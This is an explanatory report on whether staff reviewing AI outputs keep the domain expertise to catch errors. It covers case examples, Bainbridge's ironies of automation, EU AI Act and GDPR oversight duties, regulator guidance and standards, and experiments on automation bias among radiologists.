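# Judging whether staff still have the expertise to catch AI errors

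## What a person needs in order to catch an AI system's error

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor its outputs and can correct, reject or stop them. Organisations rely on it in medicine, education, finance and law, where a wrong output can do harm, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. A reviewer is a member of staff whose job includes judging whether individual outputs are right. Reviewers draw on domain expertise, which is knowledge and skill in the subject of the decision, such as radiology or benefits law, rather than knowledge of the AI system.

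A reviewer's presence does not by itself reduce harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By either measure, requiring a reviewer to sign every output helps only if the reviewer stops the wrong ones.

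### The steps of catching an error

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the letter to his family doctor's practice. The practice used Annie, an AI tool that drafts summaries of incoming medical documents for a person to check before filing. The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie's summary from about that time did not mention it. The summary listed chest pain, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and drugs and doses for type 2 diabetes. It also gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

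According to a health service representative, the practice's reviewer, a medical summariser, spotted the mistake and began correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version instead. The false diagnosis stayed in the record until a nurse, seeing the man for a routine blood test, questioned it and went through his notes with him.

To catch an error like this one, a reviewer has to look at the output, work out independently what it should contain, notice the difference, trust their own judgement over the output, and act.

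To catch an error, a person needs time to check the AI's output and access to the underlying evidence. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 AI-graded test answers to check in 20 minutes, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Access matters as much, because the output alone may contain no sign of the error. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the note, that turned a test result of "null demyelination" into "demyelination", a form of nerve damage, in a note that still read well. The patient was a health professional, according to Pplware's *IA que transcreve consultas médicas está a trocar nomes de medicamentos*,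 and the hospital corrected the note only after she queried her scan result.

Domain expertise helps most in forming an independent expectation of what the AI's output should contain. A summariser who has read a hospital letter about tonsillitis expects the summary to mention a throat infection and not heart disease. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, had a more detailed expectation when he read a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for the Australian government with AI help. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Rudge came across a book he had never heard of, credited to a Sydney colleague but with a title outside her field. A reader from another discipline could have looked up the title but would have had no particular reason to.

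Some discrepancies are obvious to anyone who looks, such as a hospital in Health City. Others involve a single word and are easy to miss. In a May 2024 paper by Google researchers, the medical AI model Med-Gemini reported an old infarct in the "basilar ganglia". No such structure exists, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* notes that the term conflates two separate parts of the brain. Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* reports that nobody caught the error for more than a year, until a neurologist flagged it. Google called it a typo. Knowing the system's weak points helps at this step too, because a reviewer who knows that language models invent references will check the references first.

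A person who suspects an error then needs to resolve their doubt about it. *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government over a report* (Graell, 2025) describes how Rudge checked the references twice and knocked on colleagues' doors to ask about their own books before he drew his conclusion. A junior reviewer with nobody to ask may well decide that a system that has been right all week is right this time too.

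To act on an error, a person needs the authority to overrule the output and a working way to do so. Rudge had no authority over the report and went to the press. The summariser in London had the authority and apparently the knowledge, but failed at the last step because of a distraction. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out conditions for overseers that allow for such a failure. Faas and colleagues explain that, under these conditions, an overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control (not being exhausted, for instance) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

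Managers can give staff access to the source documents and the power to overrule the system within a day, and can free up time as soon as they are willing to pay for it. Teaching staff where the system tends to go wrong takes longer, perhaps weeks, and somebody has to repeat the lesson when the system changes. Domain expertise takes years to develop, as does the confidence that comes from having often been right. If an organisation discovers after an accident that its reviewers lack expertise, it cannot create that expertise with a new policy, but it can hire people who have it, if any are available.

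### Routine and non-routine cases

How much expertise a reviewer needs depends on the case. Routine cases are common ones on which the AI system has been validated and is usually right. Non-routine cases are rare, new or unusually complex, and the system is less reliable or untested on them.

British family doctors already see this divide in AI scribes. In a survey reported in *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, 2026), they described clear gains in efficiency but worried about accuracy, especially in complex and multilingual consultations. Pplware cites an Uppsala University researcher who also raises concerns about consultations with more than one person present. Blease works at Uppsala, so both sources may reflect the same person's opinion. Doctors' worries are also weaker evidence than a count of errors. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a system with little exposure to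 such consultations.

Reviewers know what to expect in a routine case because they have seen hundreds like it, but in an unusual case they have to use deeper knowledge, such as how a disease progresses or what a benefit rule is for, to work out what to expect. Often they must first realise that the case only resembles a common one. The output may give no hint of this, since an AI scribe writes as fluently about a rare condition as about a cold.

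Reviewers get little practice with non-routine cases. Suppose a reviewer handles 20 cases a day and one in 200 is non-routine. That reviewer sees a non-routine case every ten working days on average, usually with the AI system's answer already on the screen. Handling routine cases used to help reviewers notice the unusual ones, but the AI system now handles the routine cases too.

### Bainbridge's argument

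*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines this problem for people who run chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

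Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who was once experienced but has only been watching may now control the process like an inexperienced one. If the readings swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but are unlikely to have either.

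Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching alone does not replace this practice. Bainbridge noticed that the people who monitored automated plants in her day had once run plants by hand, and that employers were relying on skills the next generation of operators could not be expected to have.

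Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must make decisions with very little information.

An operator whose only job is to watch and raise the alarm still has to stay attentive. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

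Bainbridge's most serious objection is that management installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, he cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate in the first place, he has no sound basis for preferring his own answer. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She ends by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

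Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, most of them about process control, and not all of it applies to a person reviewing text or scans. Physical skill matters less in that work, and so, often, does speed. Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and a reviewer with an afternoon and the source documents can settle questions that an operator with ten seconds cannot.

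Other parts of Bainbridge's argument fit AI systems better than they fitted chemical plants. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but when an AI scribe drops the word "null", the error is hard to notice. Time pressure also returns with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and point out that agents produce actions and text faster than users can meaningfully review.

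### Four conditions that look alike

Suppose an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding wrongly clears one, and a radiologist approves the result. A manager looking at the log sees a wrong output and an approval. At least four conditions could explain this, and Mitchell and colleagues discuss all of them.

The radiologist may once have read such scans well and lost the skill through lack of practice (deskilling), or she may never have had it. A junior who trained after the tool arrived and has mostly approved its reports has no earlier skill to recover, so a refresher course would not be enough.

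She may also be able to find the bleed on a scan without the tool, but have given more weight to the tool not flagging anything than to what she could see. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or lack of output, despite other available evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* links it particularly to highly reliable systems, where deferring is usually the right choice.

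Finally, a radiologist may have the skill and the independence but have lost track of the situation. After an hour of passively clearing scans, she may not notice that a patient has come back after a fall. Researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who move from doing the work to watching it lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening now. A few minutes with the patient's history might restore that awareness, but it would not help a radiologist who cannot recognise a bleed.

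The same person can lack a needed skill and also defer to the AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Each of these conditions can lower a reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from noise and treats missed errors and false alarms separately.

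Take 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong, and three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject | 40 | 19 | 80% | 2% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 10 | 190 | 20% | 20% |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 950 | 100% | 100% |

The reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is no safeguard, because the rejections don't show where the errors are. Only 5% of the rejected outputs are wrong, the same share as before the review. Someone must now redo all 1,000 cases, which the organisation could have done without the AI system or the reviewer. If a rejection stops a benefit payment in the meantime, 950 people lose money they were owed. By contrast, when the reviewer who knows the subject rejects an output, it is wrong about two times in three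 (40 of 59).

A reviewer helps by rejecting wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Someone who rejects outputs at random rejects both at the same rate. Telling staff to be more suspicious will usually make them reject more of both. To widen the gap between the two rates, they need to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, through expertise, better evidence or more time.

### Domain experts and oversight specialists

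Not every overseer is an expert in the subject. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues separate work on single outputs, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for one patient, from work on the whole system, such as a designer watching for drift (a change in the model's performance over time).

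An oversight specialist with no medical training could have stopped the Annie summary by noticing the problem with the address, or that the letter and the summary described different illnesses. The same person could look up every book in a reference list and find the invented ones. They would find it much harder to catch a well-formed output that is wrong in substance. Rudge also found that the Deloitte report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*. A library catalogue would confirm that such a book exists, but only someone who knows the book, or has time to read it, would see that the report misused it.

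Domain experts miss other problems, such as those that appear only across many cases. A radiologist who sees one patient at a time probably won't notice that the AI tool has been missing slightly more bleeds since last spring, or that it does worse for one group of patients. She also can't tell from her knowledge of radiology which kinds of scan the tool handles badly. An oversight specialist who tracks the tool's results can tell her, and can send her the doubtful scans. She still has to read them herself, and she needs the patient's history and the authority to overrule the tool.

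## What laws, regulators and standards say about the competence of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it does not define competence. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in medical devices. The Act splits duties between a system's provider, such as a company that sells credit-scoring software, and its deployer, such as a bank that uses the software.

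### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 sets duties for the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

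- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

Most of these abilities depend on knowing the AI system. A credit officer can learn from a manual what a score of 412 means, which applicants the system scores unreliably and where the stop button is. But she has to know about lending to see that 412 is wrong for a particular applicant, and a provider cannot build that knowledge into its product.

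Article 13 requires the provider to give the bank instructions for use that state the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that may lower it and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The bank can use this information to start a list of the non-routine cases its reviewers need to be able to judge.

Article 26(2) of the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but it does not specify the subject in which they must be competent. The Act is more precise about staff at the national authorities that approve and monitor certification bodies. Article 28(7) requires them to have the expertise their function needs, in fields such as information technology, AI and law.

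A bank could read Article 26(2) narrowly and train its credit officers only in how the scoring system works. Recital 91, in the Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports this reading, because AI literacy is the only kind of competence it singles out for overseers. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The broader reading is based on the purpose of oversight, which under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A credit officer who cannot recognise a wrong score does little to reduce the risk that the bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, so on this reading the "necessary" competence includes knowledge of lending. This reading seems better, since Article 26(2) lists competence separately from training and the recital mentions AI literacy as one part of competence. No court has settled the matter because the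 duty does not yet apply.

Article 26(2) also applies to deskilling, because its wording requires overseers to have the necessary competence while they do the job, not only when the bank appoints them. If credit officers have forgotten how to assess a loan after three years of approving scores, the bank would arguably be in breach. But the article does not require the bank to check whether its officers have lost that skill.

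### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must record who they were. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

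A second checker helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the same blurred images mislead both of them, the figure could be as high as 20%, in which case the second check adds nothing. The figure is likely to be closer to 20% when both people have the same gap in their skill at comparing faces, and the Act does not require a deployer to measure that skill.

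### AI literacy after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 4 covers a much wider group, all staff and others who operate or use any AI system on the organisation's behalf. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that these people had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The regulation also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, to adopt recommendations.

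Even the original Article 4 did not require domain expertise. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A certificate from an AI literacy course is therefore weak evidence that a credit officer can assess a loan.

The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2), so a deployer of a high-risk system cannot use the less strict Article 4 to justify appointing less competent overseers.

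### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so organisations should not plan on a further extension.

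Systems already on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a further deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities. A private bank that installed its credit-scoring system in 2025 and never changed it significantly might therefore not have to comply with Article 26(2). Its credit officers would also have had more time to lose their skills than staff at a bank that bought a system in 2028, because they would have relied on theirs for longer.

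### Guidance still to come

The Commission planned to develop guidelines explaining the duties during 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists one set on the high-risk requirements, which would cover Article 14, and another on the obligations of providers and deployers, which would cover Article 26. As of late November 2026, the Commission appears to have issued neither.

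*AI Act Update* (Vogel, 2026) describes the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. They are not strictly binding, though they will influence regulators. In July the Commission adopted its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which concern duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Neither document sets a standard for an overseer's competence.

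Article 27 will also require some deployers to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers are public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Their assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, and they must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

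On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, open for comment until 15 January 2027. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27(1), and deployers will have to use the final version. But Article 27(1) requires a description of oversight, and a bank can describe its review process in detail without showing that its reviewers catch errors.

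### Meaningful human involvement under the GDPR

EU data protection law already applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

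Article 22 of the GDPR applies to solely automated decisions. For a decision to fall outside it, the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making say that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 therefore applies if a credit officer approves every score without thinking, but not if she actually decides whether to lend. The authorities also advise organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far and at what stage a human is involved.

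Under this test, a credit officer who doesn't understand lending might be free to overrule the score but have no sound basis for doing so, so the bank's claim that a human was involved could be challenged. The guidelines do not explain how to measure competence. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

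Overseers can also have formal authority to override a system but little practical ability to do so. The EDPS's 2025 TechDispatch, a briefing on human oversight, describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could officially override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In such an office, even an adviser who knew the local job market well could have failed the test of meaningful involvement.

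The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention treats the reviewer as one factor alongside technology and design, the work process and governance.

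### What the EDPS suggests about expertise

The TechDispatch deals with domain expertise more directly than the AI Act does. It says some automated decisions are difficult or impossible to understand and challenge without expert knowledge. Its examples are brain and body scans (MRI) and mortgage credit scores. Effective oversight of these might only be possible if the operator has expertise in the field, such as radiology or finance. The EDPS says the briefing offers no legal interpretation, so it does not settle what Article 26(2) means.

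Most of its detailed advice concerns training, though not in domain expertise. Operators should learn how the system works, what its limits are, how to approve or reject an output, how to regain control, and which kind of error does more harm. They should also see a sample of cases where the system was wrong, because research has shown that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias.

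The briefing also recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess how much danger people face from domestic violence. According to an external audit, officers went along with its recommendation 95 times in 100. The EDPS treats this rate as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgement. The rate does not prove that they weren't, since the recommendations may usually have been right.

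In May 2026 the EDPS turned the briefing into a list of controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but the EDPS warns that it is not a formal test of compliance. Under the heading "Users are qualified in the relevant domain", the checklist has one control, an up-to-date competency matrix (a table of roles and the skills each requires) for each role dealing with critical systems. The checklist describes using the matrix to assess candidates, so the matrix would show which skills a reviewer needed when hired, but not whether she still has them five years later.

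Other controls come closer to measuring current skill:

- Organisations should periodically test how operators decide without the automated system.
- They should regularly introduce simulated anomalies where this will not harm operators' performance or affect individuals, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond.
- They should set performance indicators for oversight, with the error detection rate and override frequency as examples.
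- They should re-evaluate the oversight protocol whenever the automated system changes, because earlier training may be out of date.

An organisation that did all this would know far more about its reviewers than one that kept only training certificates. The checklist doesn't include a pass mark, a testing interval or advice on what to do with an experienced operator who fails, so each institution has to decide those.

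### Spain's forced-error mode

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends a similar test in its guide to Article 14, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (10 December 2025). The guide came from a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. It is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus.

AESIA's guide suggests that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the AI system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer uses it before the system goes live, and also as a training exercise, to see whether staff notice the errors or trust the system too much. In the guide's example, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to identify the problem, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one.

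The last step tests domain expertise, because a doctor who rejected every dose would still have to supply the right one. In AESIA's second example, an official has to correct an amount of financial aid that does not match a family's income and needs, so being suspicious is not enough to pass there either.

AESIA confines the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in a live system could cause real harm. If the doctor missed the planted insulin dose, the patient might inject it. The deployer can still run the test at any time in a separate environment with data and cases like those in live use. The EDPS checklist is less strict about where tests take place, but it requires that they not affect individuals, which would also rule out the insulin example in live use. The results of such tests depend heavily on practical details, including how to keep staff from guessing that they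 are being watched.

The guide also states that reviewers must be properly trained in "the business process supported by the system", because they make the final decision. This is close to a requirement for domain expertise, and AESIA derives it from the article on automation bias. Organisations should also evaluate staff after training to check what they have learned. In the insulin example, this evaluation follows a continuous plan, with special attention whenever there is a new version of the model or its data.

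### International and European standards

Technical standards could fill in what the AI Act leaves open. If a high-risk system follows a harmonised European standard, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. AESIA's guide cites a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which was still in development in December 2025. The presumption does not apply to systems that follow a standard still in draft.

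A final standard would also have limits, because harmonised standards mainly serve providers, who have to show that their systems meet the Act's requirements. A software company could follow the standard fully and still sell its credit-scoring system to a bank where nobody can assess a loan.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. This management-system standard describes how an organisation should run its processes, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to work out what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance. The organisation must make sure these people are competent through education, training or experience, act where they fall short, check whether the action worked and keep documents as evidence.

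The clause usefully requires the organisation to write down a standard and compare people with it, but lets the organisation choose the standard. A bank could decide that its credit officers need a two-hour course on the scoring system, file the attendance records and satisfy an auditor who accepted that decision. It would make much better use of the clause by listing the kinds of loan error its staff must recognise.

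ISO/IEC 42105 deals specifically with human oversight. ISO and IEC were still developing it in 2025. They intended it as guidance, so it would not set requirements for certification.

### United States

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 26(2) for private companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under MAP 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document processes for operator and practitioner proficiency with "AI system performance and trustworthiness", along with relevant technical standards and certifications. Under MAP 3.5, they should do the same for human oversight processes.

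MAP 3.4 concerns proficiency with the AI system, not domain expertise. The word "proficiency" does suggest something an organisation can measure, which the AI Act does not provide.

Federal agencies have firmer rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21, replacing one from 2024. It covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The minimum practices it requires of agencies include giving operators enough training and assessment to interpret and act on the output and manage the risks, and providing suitable human oversight and accountability.

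M-25-21 pairs training with assessment, so an agency cannot easily argue that attending a course is enough. It sets no common test or pass mark. OMB can replace the memorandum without new legislation, as it did with the 2024 one, so anyone relying on M-25-21 should check that it is still current.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Who must be competent | In what | How it is shown | Re-testing |
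|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | People a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people who confirm a remote biometric match | Not specified | Logs identify them, but not their skill | None |
| AI Act, Article 4, as amended | Staff and others who operate or use AI | AI literacy | Measures that support learning; no guaranteed level | None |
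| 2018 guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | The person who reviews the decision | Enough to change the decision | Record of human involvement in the impact assessment | None |
| EDPS checklist (voluntary) | Users and operators in EU institutions | The relevant domain, the system's limits, automation bias | Competency matrix, unaided tests, simulated anomalies | Periodic, with no set interval |
| AESIA guide (voluntary) | People who work with the system | The system, its governance and the business process | Evaluation after training, forced errors | Possible at any time; continuous in the insulin example |
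| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 7.2 (voluntary) | People whose work affects AI performance | Whatever the organisation finds necessary | Documents | No set interval |
| NIST framework, MAP 3.4 (voluntary) | Operators and practitioners | The AI system's performance and trustworthiness | The organisation's own documented assessment | No set interval |
| OMB M-25-21 | People who operate high-impact AI in federal agencies | Interpreting and acting on output, managing risks | Training and assessment | No set interval |

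The more binding texts are mostly vaguer about competence. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, for example, leaves deployers to define competence themselves and to decide how and when to test it.

### Keeping competence once AI does the routine work

None of these texts explains how an organisation can keep its staff competent once an AI system has taken over the routine cases. The EDPS checklist comes closest, because it includes periodic tests without the automated system. These could reveal that a reviewer's skill has declined, but they would not prevent the decline. A credit officer who assesses ten loans unaided in an annual test, and approves the AI system's scores for the rest of the year, gets very little practice from the test.

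The checklist also suggests rotating operators across tasks to avoid habituation. Whether this would preserve expertise depends on the tasks. A credit officer who moves from approving AI scores for car loans to approving them for mortgages is still not assessing any loans herself. Rotation would give her practice if one of the tasks were deciding some applications without the score, but the checklist does not specify that.

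AESIA's continuous evaluation focuses especially on new versions of the system, when staff may not know what has changed. Staff can also lose expertise while the system stays the same, and an evaluation prompted only by updates would miss this. Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 could cover the problem if an organisation listed unaided practice among its needs, and a strict reading of Article 26(2) would make the deployer responsible for the result. In both cases the organisation has to work out the method.

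Regulators can write more specific rules, as those in aviation and nuclear power do when they require certain staff to have recent practice. None of the AI texts in the table sets a comparable minimum for practice, such as a number of cases a reviewer must decide unaided each month.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to policies that rely on human oversight. He examined 41 of them and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the role these policies give them. He also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would otherwise struggle to justify an unreliable algorithm can adopt it by promising that a person will check the output. If that person misses an error, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to them.

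IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how overseers can have domain expertise and still struggle to catch an AI system's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recounts that the system sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients, and that its providers assumed oncologists' expertise was enough to catch the errors. Many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

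Reviewers may also share a system's faults or put their employer's interests first. The EDPS describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, of 1,400 professionals working on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. The study supports Green on bias, but it doesn't show whether the same professionals could spot a factual error, such as a misread salary.

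Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not treat oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. In its checklist, the EDPS similarly says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production until it is fixed. These rules answer Green's objection only if organisations follow them. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) found that many AI providers focus on human oversight to reduce risk, and warned that it is not a blanket solution.

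The AI Act also removes one incentive to add a reviewer for show. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A bank therefore cannot avoid the Act's duties by having a credit officer review the system's scores. The GDPR leaves that incentive in place, because Article 22 does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. Green's objection is therefore stronger under the GDPR, and regulators have more reason to check that the reviewer is competent.

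Johann Laux accepts much of Green's argument but offers a more radical reply. In a 2023 proposal summarised by the EDPS, he calls for "institutionalised distrust", meaning that organisations should design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. They would have to justify using an automated system at all, limit how long a person serves as overseer, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of empirical tests of how well oversight works. Affected people could challenge the organisations in court.

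Fixed terms could work against expertise, since a reviewer who rotates out after two years takes her experience with her. Laux gives the example of term limits for an auditor or a member of a review panel, for whom independence may matter more. The case for rotation is much weaker for a radiologist who checks individual scans.

Green still accepts human checks on algorithms, but before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to show that the algorithm is appropriate, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and give the public a say. Laux's published test results would serve much the same purpose. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a deployer start using a high-risk system without first measuring whether its overseers can catch the system's errors.

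## Whether domain expertise helps people catch AI errors

People who know a subject well generally catch more of an AI system's errors than people who don't, but they still miss many. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and comparing how more and less experienced people respond. Most of these experiments involve doctors, and most measure expertise by years of practice or seniority. These measures are imperfect, because a radiologist with 15 years of practice has more confidence and standing than a trainee as well as more knowledge.

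### Early findings on experts

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency (checking an automated system too little). They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices and that simple practice or training does not remove them. Both tend to occur when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who is busy on the radio can miss a wrong reading that she would recognise immediately if she looked at it.

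Experts could be susceptible to AI errors and still be much less susceptible than novices. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, and saw a suggested category for each scan, supposedly from an AI system. The system was fictitious, and the researchers made its first 10 suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

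When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three groups of radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The very experienced group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced group on these mammograms, but still got over half of them wrong.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these percentages to real clinics. The experiment's AI suggestions were wrong 12 times in 40, much more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how many they would have rated correctly alone. The experienced group may have read mammograms better, trusted their own reading more,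 or both.

### False alarms and missed findings on scans

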